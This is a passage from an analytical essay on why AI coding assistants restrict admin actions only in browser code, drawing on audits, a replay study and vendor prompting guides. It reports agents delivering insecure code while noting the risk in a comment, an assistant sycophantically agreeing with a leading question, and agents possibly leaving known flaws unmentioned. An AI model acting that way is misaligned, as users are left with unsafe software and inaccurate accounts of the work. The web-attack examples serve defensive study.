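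Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested a rule much closer to the one in the project list. They had Claude Code and Codex each extend two applications, one built with FastAPI (Python) and the other with Next.js (JavaScript), and repeated every combination three times. One prompt asked for three admin endpoints, including one for deleting users, and said that all three must return a 403 to regular users. The researchers then logged in as a regular user, requested the list of users and checked for the 403.

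Both agents passed this test in all six FastAPI runs. The stated requirements they failed there concerned password storage and the maximum length of a page of search results. On Next.js, admin access control worked in some runs and failed in others with the same prompt. A broken login may explain some of these failures, because each run consisted of six prompts in sequence and a login error from the first would also make the admin test fail. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can write the server-side check when the prompt describes it explicitly, though not reliably in every framework.

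### Two developers who found the pattern

None of these studies reports on a hidden button with an open endpoint behind it. Two developers have described that pattern from their own experience.

*Vibe Coding Still Needs a Senior Engineer (For Now)* was published by grith, a company that plans to sell a security product for coding agents. It describes how a grith engineer spent about two hours reviewing an internal tool that a colleague had built with an AI coding tool. The tool had one serverless function for creating and deleting users and resetting their passwords. The function held a secret key with full access to the database and didn't check who was calling it. The browser code hid the admin button from non-admins, but anyone who knew the function's address could use it to create an admin account, even without logging in.

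The database had a similar gap. When the colleague asked for support for multiple users, the AI tool created three new tables and protected them properly with row-level security. It left the five existing tables, which held the business data, unchanged. Unless someone had protected those separately, a warehouse worker could delete the client list from the browser's console.

In the blog post, the prompt for the admin function is "build me a function that lets admins create users". It names an action and no screen element, so it isn't a permission request phrased as an interface change. Because it lacks the word "only", it doesn't expressly deny the permission to anyone else, though few people would read it as letting everyone create users.

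Wes Bos, who hosts a podcast for web developers with Scott Tolinski, had a similar experience with a much smaller project, a grid of LED lights that he wanted to control over the web. They discuss it in the August 2025 episode *Vibe Coding's Huge Problem* (Bos and Tolinski, 2025). Bos planned to put a cookie with a secret value in his own browser, and he asked Cursor to protect the application's routes by checking for it. Cursor wrote code that checked for the cookie in the browser before a click but left the route itself open. It also added an error message that told visitors without access which cookie and value to add.

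Bos noticed and asked whether the check was running on the client side. The assistant immediately agreed that checking admin access there would be completely insecure. His question was leading, and assistants tend to agree with their users, so its agreement means little. But the assistant stated the correct principle minutes after writing code that broke it, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

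Bos's request wasn't phrased as an interface change either. "Protect these routes" refers to addresses, but web developers use "route" for both pages the browser displays and endpoints on the server. An assistant that took it to mean pages might well have produced the code he received.

The two anecdotes show that the pattern occurs in practice, and that it can occur even when the request doesn't mention a button. They are too few to show how common it is, and grith has a commercial interest in describing AI-written code as risky.

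### An experiment on the wording

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the wording. Deng and colleagues didn't have the original requests for the applications they audited. They later reran some of the tasks with different prompt styles, but didn't compare requests about what users can "see" with requests about what they "may" do. Tenzai gave every agent the same prompts, and so did Ong and Vikati. Describing a permission as an interface change might make a missing check much more likely, or it might make no difference because assistants leave the check out anyway.

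An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving an agent the same application many times and changing one sentence. The project list would serve well. It already has a login, a role for each user and a page that shows the projects, but nobody can delete anything yet. Half of the runs would start with this prompt:

> Add a way to delete projects from the list. Only admins should see the delete button.

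The other half would start with this one:

> Add a way to delete projects from the list. Only admins may delete projects.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, its settings and the rest of the code. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the application, so that the agent can't build on its earlier work. A script then tests the result:

1. It logs in as an admin, deletes project 41 through the page, and records the request that the browser sends. If the deletion fails, the run doesn't count, because an application in which nobody can delete anything would otherwise pass as secure.
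2. It logs in as a member and records whether the delete button appears.
3. Still logged in as the member, it sends the recorded request with 42 in place of 41.
4. It looks in the database to see whether project 42 still exists. With row-level security, the status code alone isn't enough.
5. If project 42 is still there, the script logs out and sends the request once more, which would catch a flaw like the one in Claude Code's shop.

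The main result compares the two prompts by the share of valid runs in which project 42 still exists at the end. The button needs its own score because the two wordings could fail in opposite ways. An agent given "only admins may delete projects" might guard the endpoint but still show members a delete button that only produces an error.

Three runs per prompt would be too few, because Ong and Vikati's Next.js results varied so much between identical runs. Suppose the check is present in 50% of runs with the interface wording and in 75% with the other. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the experiment would need about 58 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. It would also need more than one application and more than one model, since a result for the project list alone might depend on a quirk of its code.

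A second version of the experiment should start from an application that already has a deletion endpoint without a role check. Because the server code already works, a request about the button can seem to require changing only the browser code. The wording of the request might matter more in this version than in an application where the agent has to write the endpoint and decide who may call it.

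The experiment also needs a request that calls for no new server-side restriction, to catch agents that add refusals everywhere. This could be a request that only free users should see the upgrade banner. The server should still accept an upgrade request from a paying customer who wants a larger plan. An agent that blocks that customer has mistaken a request about who sees the banner for a rule about who can upgrade.

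If project 42 survives equally often under both wordings, the choice between "see" and "may" doesn't cause the missing checks in these applications. If it survives less often under "see", the wording causes at least some of them, and people who describe permissions by what's on the screen run a higher risk than those who name the action.

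## Literal instruction following as an explanation

If "only admins should see the delete button" does lead to fewer server-side checks than "only admins may delete projects", literal instruction following is a likely reason. An assistant that follows instructions literally does what the words specify without supplying what the speaker probably also wanted. Applied to the delete button, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

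1. The request mentions only something visible, the button, and who should see it.
2. Developers train coding assistants to do what users ask, and standing instructions often require them to keep changes small.
3. The smallest change that satisfies the words is a condition in the browser component that draws the button.
4. The assistant therefore makes that change and leaves the server alone.

Suppose that every logged-in user of the project list currently sees the button. The complete change then looks like this, with a minus sign before the removed line and plus signs before the new ones:

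```diff
-          <button onClick={() => remove(p.id)}>Delete</button>
+          {user.role === "admin" && (
+            <button onClick={() => remove(p.id)}>Delete</button>
+          )}
```

The result matches the request as worded, because admins see the delete button and members don't. But members can still delete things by calling the deletion endpoint directly, which is in another file that the user never mentioned.

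The third premise holds only if the endpoint already exists. When a user asks in one request for a way to delete projects and for limits on who can use it, the assistant has to write the endpoint, so it can't leave the server alone. An assistant that reads the request literally still has no reason to add a role check, but it is now writing the code where the check belongs. The unguarded admin function in grith's account came from a request like this, which named an action. Literal instruction following therefore better explains flaws introduced by changes to an existing application than flaws in a newly built one.

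### How literally the developers expect their models to read

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on judgments about which of several responses is better. This instruction tuning can make the model interpret instructions more or less literally, depending on which responses the judges prefer. If they mark down changes that nobody requested, the model learns to avoid making them.

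In a 2025 guide to its Claude 4 models, Anthropic said it had trained the models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and that customers who liked the older models' "above and beyond" behavior might now have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, still advises developers to explicitly request anything beyond what the task strictly requires. It warns that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted edits.

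Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the most literal behavior. Sonnet 5 "does not infer requests you didn't make", and it does not apply an instruction for one item to others unless the user says to. For example, a user who wants the same formatting in every section needs to say so. The tendency is strongest at lower levels of effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on a task. At low and medium effort, Sonnet 5 does only what the user asked for. Anthropic considers this literalness an advantage for developers who want predictable results from carefully written prompts.

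A model that behaves like this could easily hide the button without ever opening the server's code. But the guide's example is about formatting, and Anthropic gives no figures for permissions or any other kind of unstated rule.

Standing instructions can add to the effect of training. A company that builds a product on a model can attach its own text to every request, and so can many users. For developers whose assistant does too much, Anthropic suggests text that includes the sentence "Only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary." The rest of the text rules out extra features, cleanup of nearby code, and error handling for situations that can't occur. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has similar text, which includes the advice to "do the simplest thing that works well".

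Neither text forbids a server-side check. Under the capability reading, the check is "clearly necessary". Both texts make an exception for validating user input, which includes a deletion request from a browser. But an assistant that has adopted the interface reading has no reason to add a check and could reasonably count a new server rule among the extras it should avoid. The instruction to keep changes small therefore reinforces whichever reading the assistant already has.

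The same documents contain evidence against the second premise. Anthropic wrote its sample sentence because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, adding files and flexibility that nobody requested. It also reports that Fable 5 occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making a backup copy of the code. These models don't always make the smallest change, but their additions may not help here, since an assistant can add configuration options for the delete button and still leave the endpoint open to non-admins.

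OpenAI describes its newest models as less literal. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. Whether the server should reject delete requests from non-admins seems like such a question. Because Astra asks more often than earlier models, OpenAI provides sample instructions for developers who want fewer interruptions. One bans "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows, or safety/compliance checklists" about hypothetical risks. An assistant under that instruction might notice that the server accepts delete requests from non-admins and not mention it.

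Sometimes the user wants the server left alone. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* gives the example of someone who only wants to see how a new button looks, without connecting it to a route on the server. Anthropic explains that when a request leaves something open, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. An assistant that changes only the interface may therefore be guessing that the user is working on the layout, rather than following instructions literally by habit.

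### Replaying 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues, who audited the 200 vibe-coded applications, also took 70 of the flaws they had found, gave an agent the same tasks again and counted how often the flaws came back.

They chose from flaws for which they had the earlier code, could reconstruct the task and could clearly judge the result. They drew at random from these, so that the sample covered seven of their eight failure modes, and left out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. Hidden security rules, which the user's request doesn't state, account for 22 of the 70.

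Each run had four steps:

1. The researchers restored the application to its state before the flaw. They either went back to the previous commit or removed only the faulty code.
2. They wrote a prompt that asked for the same functionality as the original task and didn't reveal which security problem they were looking for.
3. The agent carried out the task.
4. The researchers examined the code by hand and recorded whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had returned.

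In the baseline configuration, the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-capability OpenAI model, with its default setup and a short prompt like one a non-expert would write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. The researchers ran each of the 70 flaws three times in all eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the flaw returned.

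| Configuration | Change from the baseline | All flaws (210 runs each) | Hidden security rules (66 runs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Production | The prompt adds that the code should be "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Hardened | The agent has a security-hardening skill, a set of reusable security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Polished | The prompt also asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
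| Self-check | The prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Professional | The prompt is detailed and gives technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% |

These rates don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes in general, because an agent had already failed every task. The comparisons between rows are more informative.

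The baseline results rule out the most extreme form of literalness. An agent that did only what the request said would have broken nearly every hidden rule, because the user hadn't stated any of them. Terra avoided the flaw in 50 of 66 baseline runs.

Still, adding "ready for production" to the prompt reduced the number of runs that violated hidden rules from 16 to 4. The phrase doesn't state the rules or provide any security knowledge, so Terra must already have been able to work out the rule in many of these tasks. With the baseline prompt, it either didn't work out the rule or didn't act on it. The security-hardening skill had a similar effect, but it is weaker evidence that Terra could already work out the rules, because the skill may have supplied knowledge that Terra lacked.

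The results for the three models also suggest that lack of knowledge explains only some of the failures. Luna broke hidden rules in 40.9% of runs, while Terra, a more capable model, broke them in 24.2%. But Sol, which is stronger than Terra, did no better on hidden rules and slightly worse overall.

Asking the agent to review its changes made no difference to hidden rules. Literal instruction following may explain this. An agent that has hidden the delete button will review only the component, because it didn't change the endpoint. Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and an agent may also review its work poorly for other reasons.

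Another failure mode, "function-fix side effects", resembles the delete-button case. For example, an admin reports an unexpected 403, and the agent removes the role check. The user has described something on the screen, and the smallest change that satisfies the description weakens the server's protection. These flaws returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs (48.1%), the highest rate of any failure mode. However, the sample has only nine such flaws, and Deng and colleagues attribute them to agents putting immediate function ahead of security, a different explanation from literal reading.

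### Why the detailed prompt did worse

The strongest support for the literalness argument comes from the professional prompt, which described the same functionality as the short one but added detailed technical instructions. The flaws returned in 96 of 210 runs, compared with 54 for the short prompt. After reading the agent's traces (records of its steps), Deng and colleagues concluded that the detailed instructions made the agent follow the specification more literally and left less room for its own judgment about security.

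For the project list, a prompt of this type might read:

> In `ProjectList.jsx`, wrap the delete button in a condition so that it renders only when `user.role === "admin"`. Keep the existing `remove` function and styling.

When a user specifies where in the interface to implement a permission, an agent that trusts the user's expertise could assume that they left out the server deliberately. With "only admins should see the delete button", the agent still has to decide how to implement the permission and may consider the endpoint as it does so.

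OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for the preceding generation of models, gives similar advice. It warns that prompts which specify too much of the process can narrow the range of solutions the model considers or lead to "overly mechanical answers", and it recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. This is general advice from a vendor, without measurements, but it makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible.

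The interpretation rests on reading traces, though, and no separate test supports it. At least two other explanations fit the same numbers. The technical details may have steered the agent toward the original design, including its flaw, in which case a less literal agent might also have reproduced the flaw. Or the longer prompt may have given the agent more to do, so it paid less attention to security. Readers can't judge how much of the flawed design the prompts contained because the paper doesn't print them in full.

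A direct test would keep the detailed prompt and add one sentence, such as "Make any other changes that this feature needs". If literal instruction following caused the extra failures, adding this sentence should prevent many of them. The replay included no such test because each configuration changed only one factor. For instance, no run combined the detailed prompt with "ready for production", so it is unknown whether that phrase would have offset the effect of the added detail.

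The result is also less certain for hidden rules than for the whole sample. Across all flaws, the rise from 25.7% to 45.7% is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. For hidden rules alone, the rise from 24.2% to 36.4% is a difference of only eight runs, and under the standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time. The test is only a rough guide because the runs come in groups of three on the same task.

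Literal instruction following should matter most when the instructions themselves are insecure, and the replay included four flaws of that type. These flaws reappeared in 7 of 12 runs with the professional prompt, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline. This increase is in the expected direction, but the weaker model reproduced the flaws in 8 of 12 runs with the short prompt, so these few runs are only weak evidence.

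### What literalness leaves unexplained

The flaws also appeared in about a quarter of the runs with the baseline prompt, which was short and non-technical and gave the agent no detailed specification to follow. One could argue that the agent followed this prompt literally too, doing no more than it required. But the same agent went beyond the prompt's wording in most of its other runs, so literal instruction following alone doesn't explain why it stopped short in these.

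Chance may be part of the explanation. In 123 of 560 combinations of flaw and configuration (22.0%), the flaw returned in some of the three runs but not in others, even though the prompt, code and model were the same each time. In those cases, the wording can only have made the flaw more or less likely.

Deng and colleagues also didn't choose tasks for being phrased as interface changes. Only some of the hidden rules concern permissions. Their printed example is instead a page that displays outside data without sanitizing it, which lets an attacker run code in the visitor's browser. They don't report how many of the 22 hidden rules involve access control, or whether any of the prompts mentioned a button. The replay therefore tests whether agents supply unstated rules in general, but it can't show that naming a visible element makes them less likely to do so.

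Anthropic's description of literal reading, which is among the plainest vendor statements on the subject, is about Claude Sonnet 5. The replay also didn't test that model, since all its runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

The traces pose another difficulty for the argument. The flaws returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of these (20.7%) the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, so it can't have failed to think of the problem. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues call this an awareness–action gap.

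The 20.7% figure is probably a minimum for how often the agent saw the risk, since an agent can notice something without writing it down. In the other 344 failing runs, where the traces don't mention the risk, the agent may or may not have noticed it. The researchers looked for acknowledged risks only in failing runs, so we don't know how often an agent recognized a risk and then fixed it, or how likely recognition is to lead to action. They also don't break down the 90 runs by configuration, which would have shown whether the detailed prompt made the agent overlook more risks or leave more known ones in place.

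### Three different failures

An assistant can leave Maya able to delete project 42 in three different ways, and literal instruction following explains only some of them.

**The assistant doesn't infer the permission rule.** It adds the condition to the component and reports that only admins can now see the delete button. Its trace doesn't mention the endpoint. It either interpreted the instruction as applying only to the interface or never considered that someone could send a delete request without clicking the button.

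**The assistant infers the rule but treats it as out of scope.** While looking in the server's code for the `remove` function's address, it notices that the endpoint accepts deletions from any logged-in user. It hides the button as requested and adds a note that the user may want to add a check on the server. A programmer who reads the note can ask for the check, but someone who is vibe coding may not read it or may not understand that members can still delete everything.

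Anthropic describes a similar pattern in code review. If a developer asks Sonnet 5 to report only serious problems, the model may examine the code as thoroughly as before, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers too minor. The developer sees fewer bugs reported and may conclude that the model has become worse at finding them. With the delete button, the developer likewise can't tell from the final code whether the assistant overlooked the endpoint or decided that it wasn't part of the job.

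The assistant may write a role check on the server but get it wrong, such as by reading the role from `req.body` or omitting the `return` after the 403. The ownership check in Claude Code's shop had a fault of this kind that let logged-out visitors bypass it.

An assistant that doesn't infer the rule and one that treats it as out of scope both fit the definition of literal instruction following, because each does what the words specify and no more. The first has misunderstood the request or how the application works, while the second has understood both but taken a narrow view of what the user authorized. The 90 runs with an acknowledged risk look most like the second case, although an agent could also leave a known flaw in place to finish sooner or because it expects the user to deal with it later. A faulty check needs another explanation, such as a programming error, because the assistant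 was already trying to enforce the rule.

The phrase "ready for production" could have helped by prompting the agent to think of rules it would otherwise have missed, or by leading it to treat rules it already had in mind as part of the task. The improvement alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Two extra versions of the prompt in the project-list experiment could help separate these possibilities. One would add a reason: "An intern deleted a client's project yesterday." This makes the capability reading easier to infer, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 tends to perform better when users explain the purpose of a request. The other would add permission: "Change any files you need to." This adds no information about what the user wants, but it removes one reason for an assistant to leave the server code unchanged.

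If the reason leads to many more server-side checks and the permission doesn't, the assistant was mostly failing to infer the rule. If the permission alone has a large effect, the assistant had more likely inferred the rule already but treated it as out of scope. If neither helps, the researchers should look in the server code for checks that the assistant tried to write but got wrong.

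## Tutorials and example code as an explanation

Literal instruction following doesn't fit the accounts of Wes Bos and grith very well, because neither request mentioned a screen element, yet in both applications only browser code applied the permission. The assistants may have been repeating patterns from example code in their training data. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public examples of roles in browser code mostly show how to display an element to some users and not to others.
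2. The matching server-side check is in another file, in another lesson, or only in a sentence of warning.
3. A model that trains on such text learns to follow "admin" and "button" with a display condition.
4. An assistant built on that model therefore writes the condition and leaves out the check.

Anyone can test the first two premises by reading some guides, but that can't confirm the third, which is about what training does to a model.

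### Seven guides

Four guides in a small, hand-picked sample cover tools for building the part of an application that runs in the browser. Two are about react-admin, a React library for administration pages: the library's own documentation, published by Marmelab, and Samagra's *User Authorisation*, which is part of another project's documentation. Refine's guide and Ant Design Pro's *Permission Management* describe similar React tools.

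The other three also deal with the server. Next.js is a framework that runs React code both in the browser and on the server, and its maintainers updated its official authentication guide in September 2026. Wieruch's *Authorization in Next.js* is for users of the same framework. SymfonyCasts' *Conditional Actions* is a lesson on Symfony, a PHP framework that runs on the server.

| Guide | What the example does | Where the server-side check is |
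|---|---|---|
| Marmelab (react-admin) | Shows a delete button only if a function called `canAccess` allows deletion | In a warning, in the documentation of a separate package for roles |
| Samagra | Shows an edit button only if the user's permissions equal "admin" | Not in the example |
| Refine | Shows a button only if a function called `useCan` allows the action | Not in the example |
| Ant Design Pro | Shows "Delete foo" or a message that the user can't delete it | Not in the example |
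| Next.js | Signs up a new user through a function on the server | In a note that links to a section on authorization |
| Wieruch | Restricts access to data | In the main text, as the first topic |
| SymfonyCasts | Restricts an edit button to super-admins | In the same lesson, before the step that hides the link |

Samagra's example contains this line:

```jsx
{permissions === 'admin' && <EditButton />}
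```

The condition is the same as the one in the project list, apart from the names. The same page shows only to admins a dashboard card with the text "Sensitive data". If a programmer wrote real data into a component that way, every visitor's browser would download it, whatever their role.

Refine's example hard-codes the role as "editor". Following a comment in the code, the reader can switch to the line that sets it to "admin" and refresh the page. This is a convenient way to demonstrate the feature without setting up a server.

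These examples cover only the display because the makers of an interface library can't write the server code without knowing what server its users will connect it to. Marmelab's documentation for its roles package, *ra-rbac*, states that the package only shows or hides elements in the browser and that developers need to "double the checks on the server-side".

SymfonyCasts starts from a request much like the one for the delete button, for an edit button that is "visible and accessible" only to super-admins. The lesson splits this into two jobs. It blocks the action on the server so that "a clever user" can't reach it by changing the address, and it hides the link so that everyone else isn't confused by it. Wieruch likewise says the most important place to enforce authorization is just before users reach the data.

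So the first two premises fit the four examples for browser tools well and the three other guides poorly. Seven guides can't show which kind is more common in a model's training data. The table also classifies only the examples. If a tool's example covers only the button, its documentation may still discuss the server on another page, as react-admin's does.

An assistant could also have learned to read Bos's "routes" as pages from sources like Ant Design Pro, which treats permissions for "routing" together with those for the menu.

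### Programmers who copied flawed tutorials

People do copy flawed examples into working software. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) looked for such copies in PHP projects. They ran six Google searches, such as "php search form", and examined the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six allowed SQL injection and three cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's input runs as code in another visitor's browser.

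Programmers often change names when they copy code, so a plain text search would miss many copies. The researchers turned the flawed snippets into templates that kept the code's structure and the flow of data between statements but accepted any variable names and any text. Some templates covered a whole tutorial, others only the vulnerable lines. They ran the templates against 64,415 GitHub projects and reviewed the matches by hand. They measured a project's popularity by its stars, which GitHub users give to show interest.

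| Popularity | Projects | Matches | Vulnerable matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 stars | 42,064 | 269 | 80 (29.7%) |
| 4 to 9 stars | 16,037 | 528 | 35 (6.6%) |
| 10 stars or more | 6,314 | 23 | 2 (8.7%) |
| All | 64,415 | 820 | 117 (14.3%) |

Eight of the 117 vulnerabilities were exact copies of code from one SQL tutorial on the first page of Google's results. The evidence that the other 109 came from tutorials is weaker, because two programmers can learn the same bad habit from different places. One template for SQL injection matched an unrelated flaw that let attackers choose which file the program opened.

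The total is about one vulnerability per 550 projects. It probably understates the copying, since the templates missed any copy to which someone had added a statement. Even so, the study shows that copying happens but doesn't show that it causes a large share of flaws.

The study is also limited as evidence about coding assistants because it examined code that people had published by 2017, not the output of language models. Its method wouldn't work for missing permission checks either, because an endpoint without a role check has no dangerous line for a template to match. Such an endpoint may also be correct in an application where everyone is allowed to delete.

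### Why injection is easier to prevent by example

Unruh and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the lower rates in the more popular projects. Those projects consistently used newer interfaces to the database that aren't open to the classic form of SQL injection. A search box for the project list shows what such an interface changes. Both of these lines look up projects by name:

```js
// Unsafe: the text becomes part of the command
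db.query(`SELECT * FROM projects WHERE name = '${name}'`);

// Safe: the database receives the text separately
db.query("SELECT * FROM projects WHERE name = $1", [name]);
```

If Maya types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box, the first line returns every project, because her text changes the command. The second line searches for a project with that name and finds none. A programmer can copy the second line into any application and get the same protection without knowing why it is safe.

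The admin check from the project list can't be reused as easily, because it is wrong in any application where members may delete their own projects or which several companies share. An example can show where a check belongs and what it looks like, but the programmer still has to know the application's permission rules.

The same difference limits the tools that search code for flaws. Duarte and colleagues point out that an analyst can define injection once for each programming language but can't do this for authorization. They ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 25 open-source projects with 30 known permission flaws, and neither found any of them. A scanner can look for a familiar type of guard, but it can't determine whether the guard is right for a particular record.

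Automatic repair has had the same problem. *FixMeUp*, an early system described in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), identifies the form of permission checks in a PHP application and inserts them where they are missing, but developers first have to mark the sensitive operations and their checks by hand.

Frameworks offer general-purpose role systems that a tutorial can teach, but *403 Forbidden?* (El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock) explains why these are not enough. A complete policy would state whether each user may perform each action on each object. Writing one is too much work, so designers assign permissions to roles instead. Roles can express that teachers may edit the grades page, but not that shoppers may cancel only their own orders.

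The researchers tested how often such rules fail on live websites by opening two accounts on each of 100 sites and swapping identifiers between them, so that one account requested the other's data. Of 584 endpoints that looked sensitive, 19 had exploitable flaws, and those 19 were on seven sites. The flaws were object-level, so they don't show how many sites rely on hidden buttons.

Results from AI-built applications partly fit the contrast. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in its 15 applications but many permission errors. However, the larger audit by Deng and colleagues found 199 injection vulnerabilities alongside 339 cases of broken access control, so assistants evidently don't always use the standard remedy for injection. Nearly half of the 199 were in browser code, so SQL injection is probably only part of the total.

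The contrast also matters less for the delete button than for most permissions, because the request leaves little to infer about who may do what, at least while only one company uses the application. The assistant still has to know that the server should enforce the rule, and an example can teach that, as the SymfonyCasts lesson does.

### Hidden controls in older software

Programmers were using hidden and disabled controls as permissions long before they had coding assistants, and not only on the web. *Finding and Exploiting Access Control Vulnerabilities in Graphical User Interfaces* (Mulliner, 2014) presents research on Windows desktop programs by Mulliner, William Robertson and Engin Kirda. They used the term "GUI element misuse" for a program's reliance on the properties of a screen element, such as its visibility, to control what a user may do.

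On Windows, a user can change these properties from outside the program with free point-and-click tools. The researchers distinguished three attacks:

- The attacker enables a disabled button and clicks it, and the program performs the action.
- The attacker makes a hidden window visible and reads the confidential data in it.
- The attacker makes a read-only field writable, changes its contents and clicks "save".

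Each attack works because the developers assumed that nobody could alter the interface from outside. The attacker doesn't need to understand the program's code or network messages, so these attacks take even less skill than Maya's console command.

The team also built GEM Miner, a program that searches for such flaws automatically:

1. It explores the application once at each level of privilege and records every screen element with its properties.
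2. It compares the records. A "New Article" button that is disabled for an ordinary user and enabled for an admin becomes a candidate. A "Help" button that is the same for both does not.
3. It changes the candidate's properties, uses it, and checks whether the action succeeded.

Some candidates failed the last step because the program had a real permission check behind the control.

The researchers tried GEM Miner on three business applications. The first was an inventory program. According to Threatpost, an unauthorized user could create and delete entries in its database. The program also opened its account-management window at startup but hid it. After someone switched from an ordinary account to the admin account and back, the admin's password was still in a hidden window. The second application managed employees and projects, and only a disabled button kept users from exporting the database.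 The third, Proffix, used read-only text fields to stop people from changing records. Its maker acknowledged the flaw and said it hadn't known about this type of problem.

Three applications are too few to show how common the practice was, but Mulliner released tools that let others check their own software. One makes every hidden window of a running program visible and takes a screenshot of each.

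Cavalli, Blouin and colleagues, in *Web GEMs*, a research poster from 2025, extended the idea to web applications. They suspect that developers trust browser code too much because the tools that prepare it for release make it hard to read. The poster defines three conditions for a vulnerability, all of which have counterparts in the project list and its variants:

| Condition | What it means | Counterpart |
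|---|---|---|
| Overpowered front end | The browser already has the data or feature, and only browser code restricts it | The page hides the salary column, but the salaries are in the data that the browser received |
| Exposed resources | The server accepts a direct request for something protected | Maya's request to delete project 42 |
| Overtrusted front end | The server relies only on the permission that the browser declares | An endpoint that reads the role from `req.body.role` |

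Cavalli and colleagues report 20 vulnerabilities "on 49 entries". The affected parties officially acknowledged three of them. The poster doesn't define an entry, so the figures can't be read as a rate of 20 in 49 applications. Two common security scanners, Burp and OWASP ZAP, couldn't detect the cases where changing an identifier gave access to another user's data.

A recent example comes from Supabase, whose database service relies on row-level security. Its dashboard, Supabase Studio, includes an AI assistant that helps users write database queries. Organizations that buy an add-on for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, can mark projects as sensitive. The dashboard is supposed to switch the assistant off for those projects.

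Anthropic's *HIPAA sensitive-project AI block enforced only client-side* reports that only the browser code blocked AI requests for sensitive projects. The server checked the organization's general AI settings but not whether the project was sensitive. A member of the organization could therefore copy an earlier request from the browser's developer tools, replace the project identifier with the sensitive project's, and resend it. The server would then send the names of that project's tables and columns to OpenAI.

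Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in May 2026 by reading the code, and rated it medium severity. Anthropic published the report in August without reproducing the attack on a running system. By then Supabase had released a patch that makes the server also look up whether the project is sensitive, so the flaw was probably real. The report doesn't state who wrote the original code, so the case isn't evidence about coding assistants, but it does show that a company with expertise in database permissions can put a rule in the wrong place.

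*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* reports that missing authorization (CWE-862) increased by 56% from 2024 to 2025 and rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Coding assistants spread over the same period, but the figure would also rise if more people were looking for such flaws.

### What the models have also read

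Models have also been trained on many warnings that hiding a button isn't security. Marmelab, Wieruch, SymfonyCasts, OWASP and MITRE all make this point in some form. Assistants can repeat it, as Cursor's did when Bos questioned its cookie check. The third premise therefore can't mean that a model has learned only the display condition.

A weaker version is more plausible. A language model produces text that is likely given the text before it. When an assistant edits `ProjectList.jsx`, the surrounding code resembles the react-admin and Refine examples, where the usual next step is to put a condition around the button. When a user asks whether the check is secure, the conversation resembles security advice, where the usual next step is a warning. The same model could therefore write the flaw and then explain it when asked.

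This version fits Bos's experience, but it would also fit many other outcomes. If an assistant writes the server-side check, one can say that the context resembled a better tutorial. Unless someone measures what a given context makes likely, the explanation is hard to refute.

Duarte and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the knowledge a model applies depends on how someone directs it. They asked an agent to look for access-control flaws in the 25 projects without further direction, and it found 3 of the 30 flaws. Their own system used the same model but had it work through each application one route at a time, stating what the code should guarantee and then trying to construct a request that would break that guarantee. The system found 19 of the 30, although a second model confirmed only 51% of all the flaws it reported.

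The model could evidently work out many permission rules that it missed when undirected. But the undirected agent also had far too much to read, since the applications had a median of 220 routes. Duarte and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to covering the routes one by one. An assistant adding a delete button has only a few files to consider, so habits from example code could matter more there, or the omissions could disappear.

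Another objection is that later training, on instructions and with rewards for working code, can strengthen or weaken what a model learned from tutorials. The application's own code may matter even more. If every other endpoint in the project list begins with a role check, an assistant that imitates nearby code has a good example to follow.

Tutorials also don't explain the Windows programs, whose developers made the same mistake in 2014 without having read a guide to React. Perhaps people and models both put the permission rule in the interface because the task describes the interface, or because the result looks finished there. If so, flawed examples come from the same mistake, and better ones might not prevent it.

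The project-list experiment could help separate the influence of examples from that of literal reading. If assistants follow instructions literally, "only admins may delete projects" should lead to a server-side check, because it names the action and no button. If they follow habits from interface examples, some assistants should still only hide the button when given that wording in a React project. Repeating the test in Symfony, where SymfonyCasts teaches hiding the button together with checking permission on the server, should then produce fewer unprotected endpoints, although a difference between two frameworks could have other causes.

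## Why tests and demonstrations do not reveal the missing check

After hiding the delete button, a programmer or an assistant usually tries out the application before calling the job done. For the project list, that would typically mean three checks:

1. Log in as an admin, click Delete and confirm that the project disappears.
2. Log in as a member and confirm that the list has no delete button.
3. Run the interface tests, small programs that draw the page and look for the button.

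One of the interface tests might look like this:

```jsx
test("members see no delete button", () => {
  render(<ProjectList projects={projects} user={{ role: "member" }} />);
  expect(screen.queryByText("Delete")).toBeNull();
});
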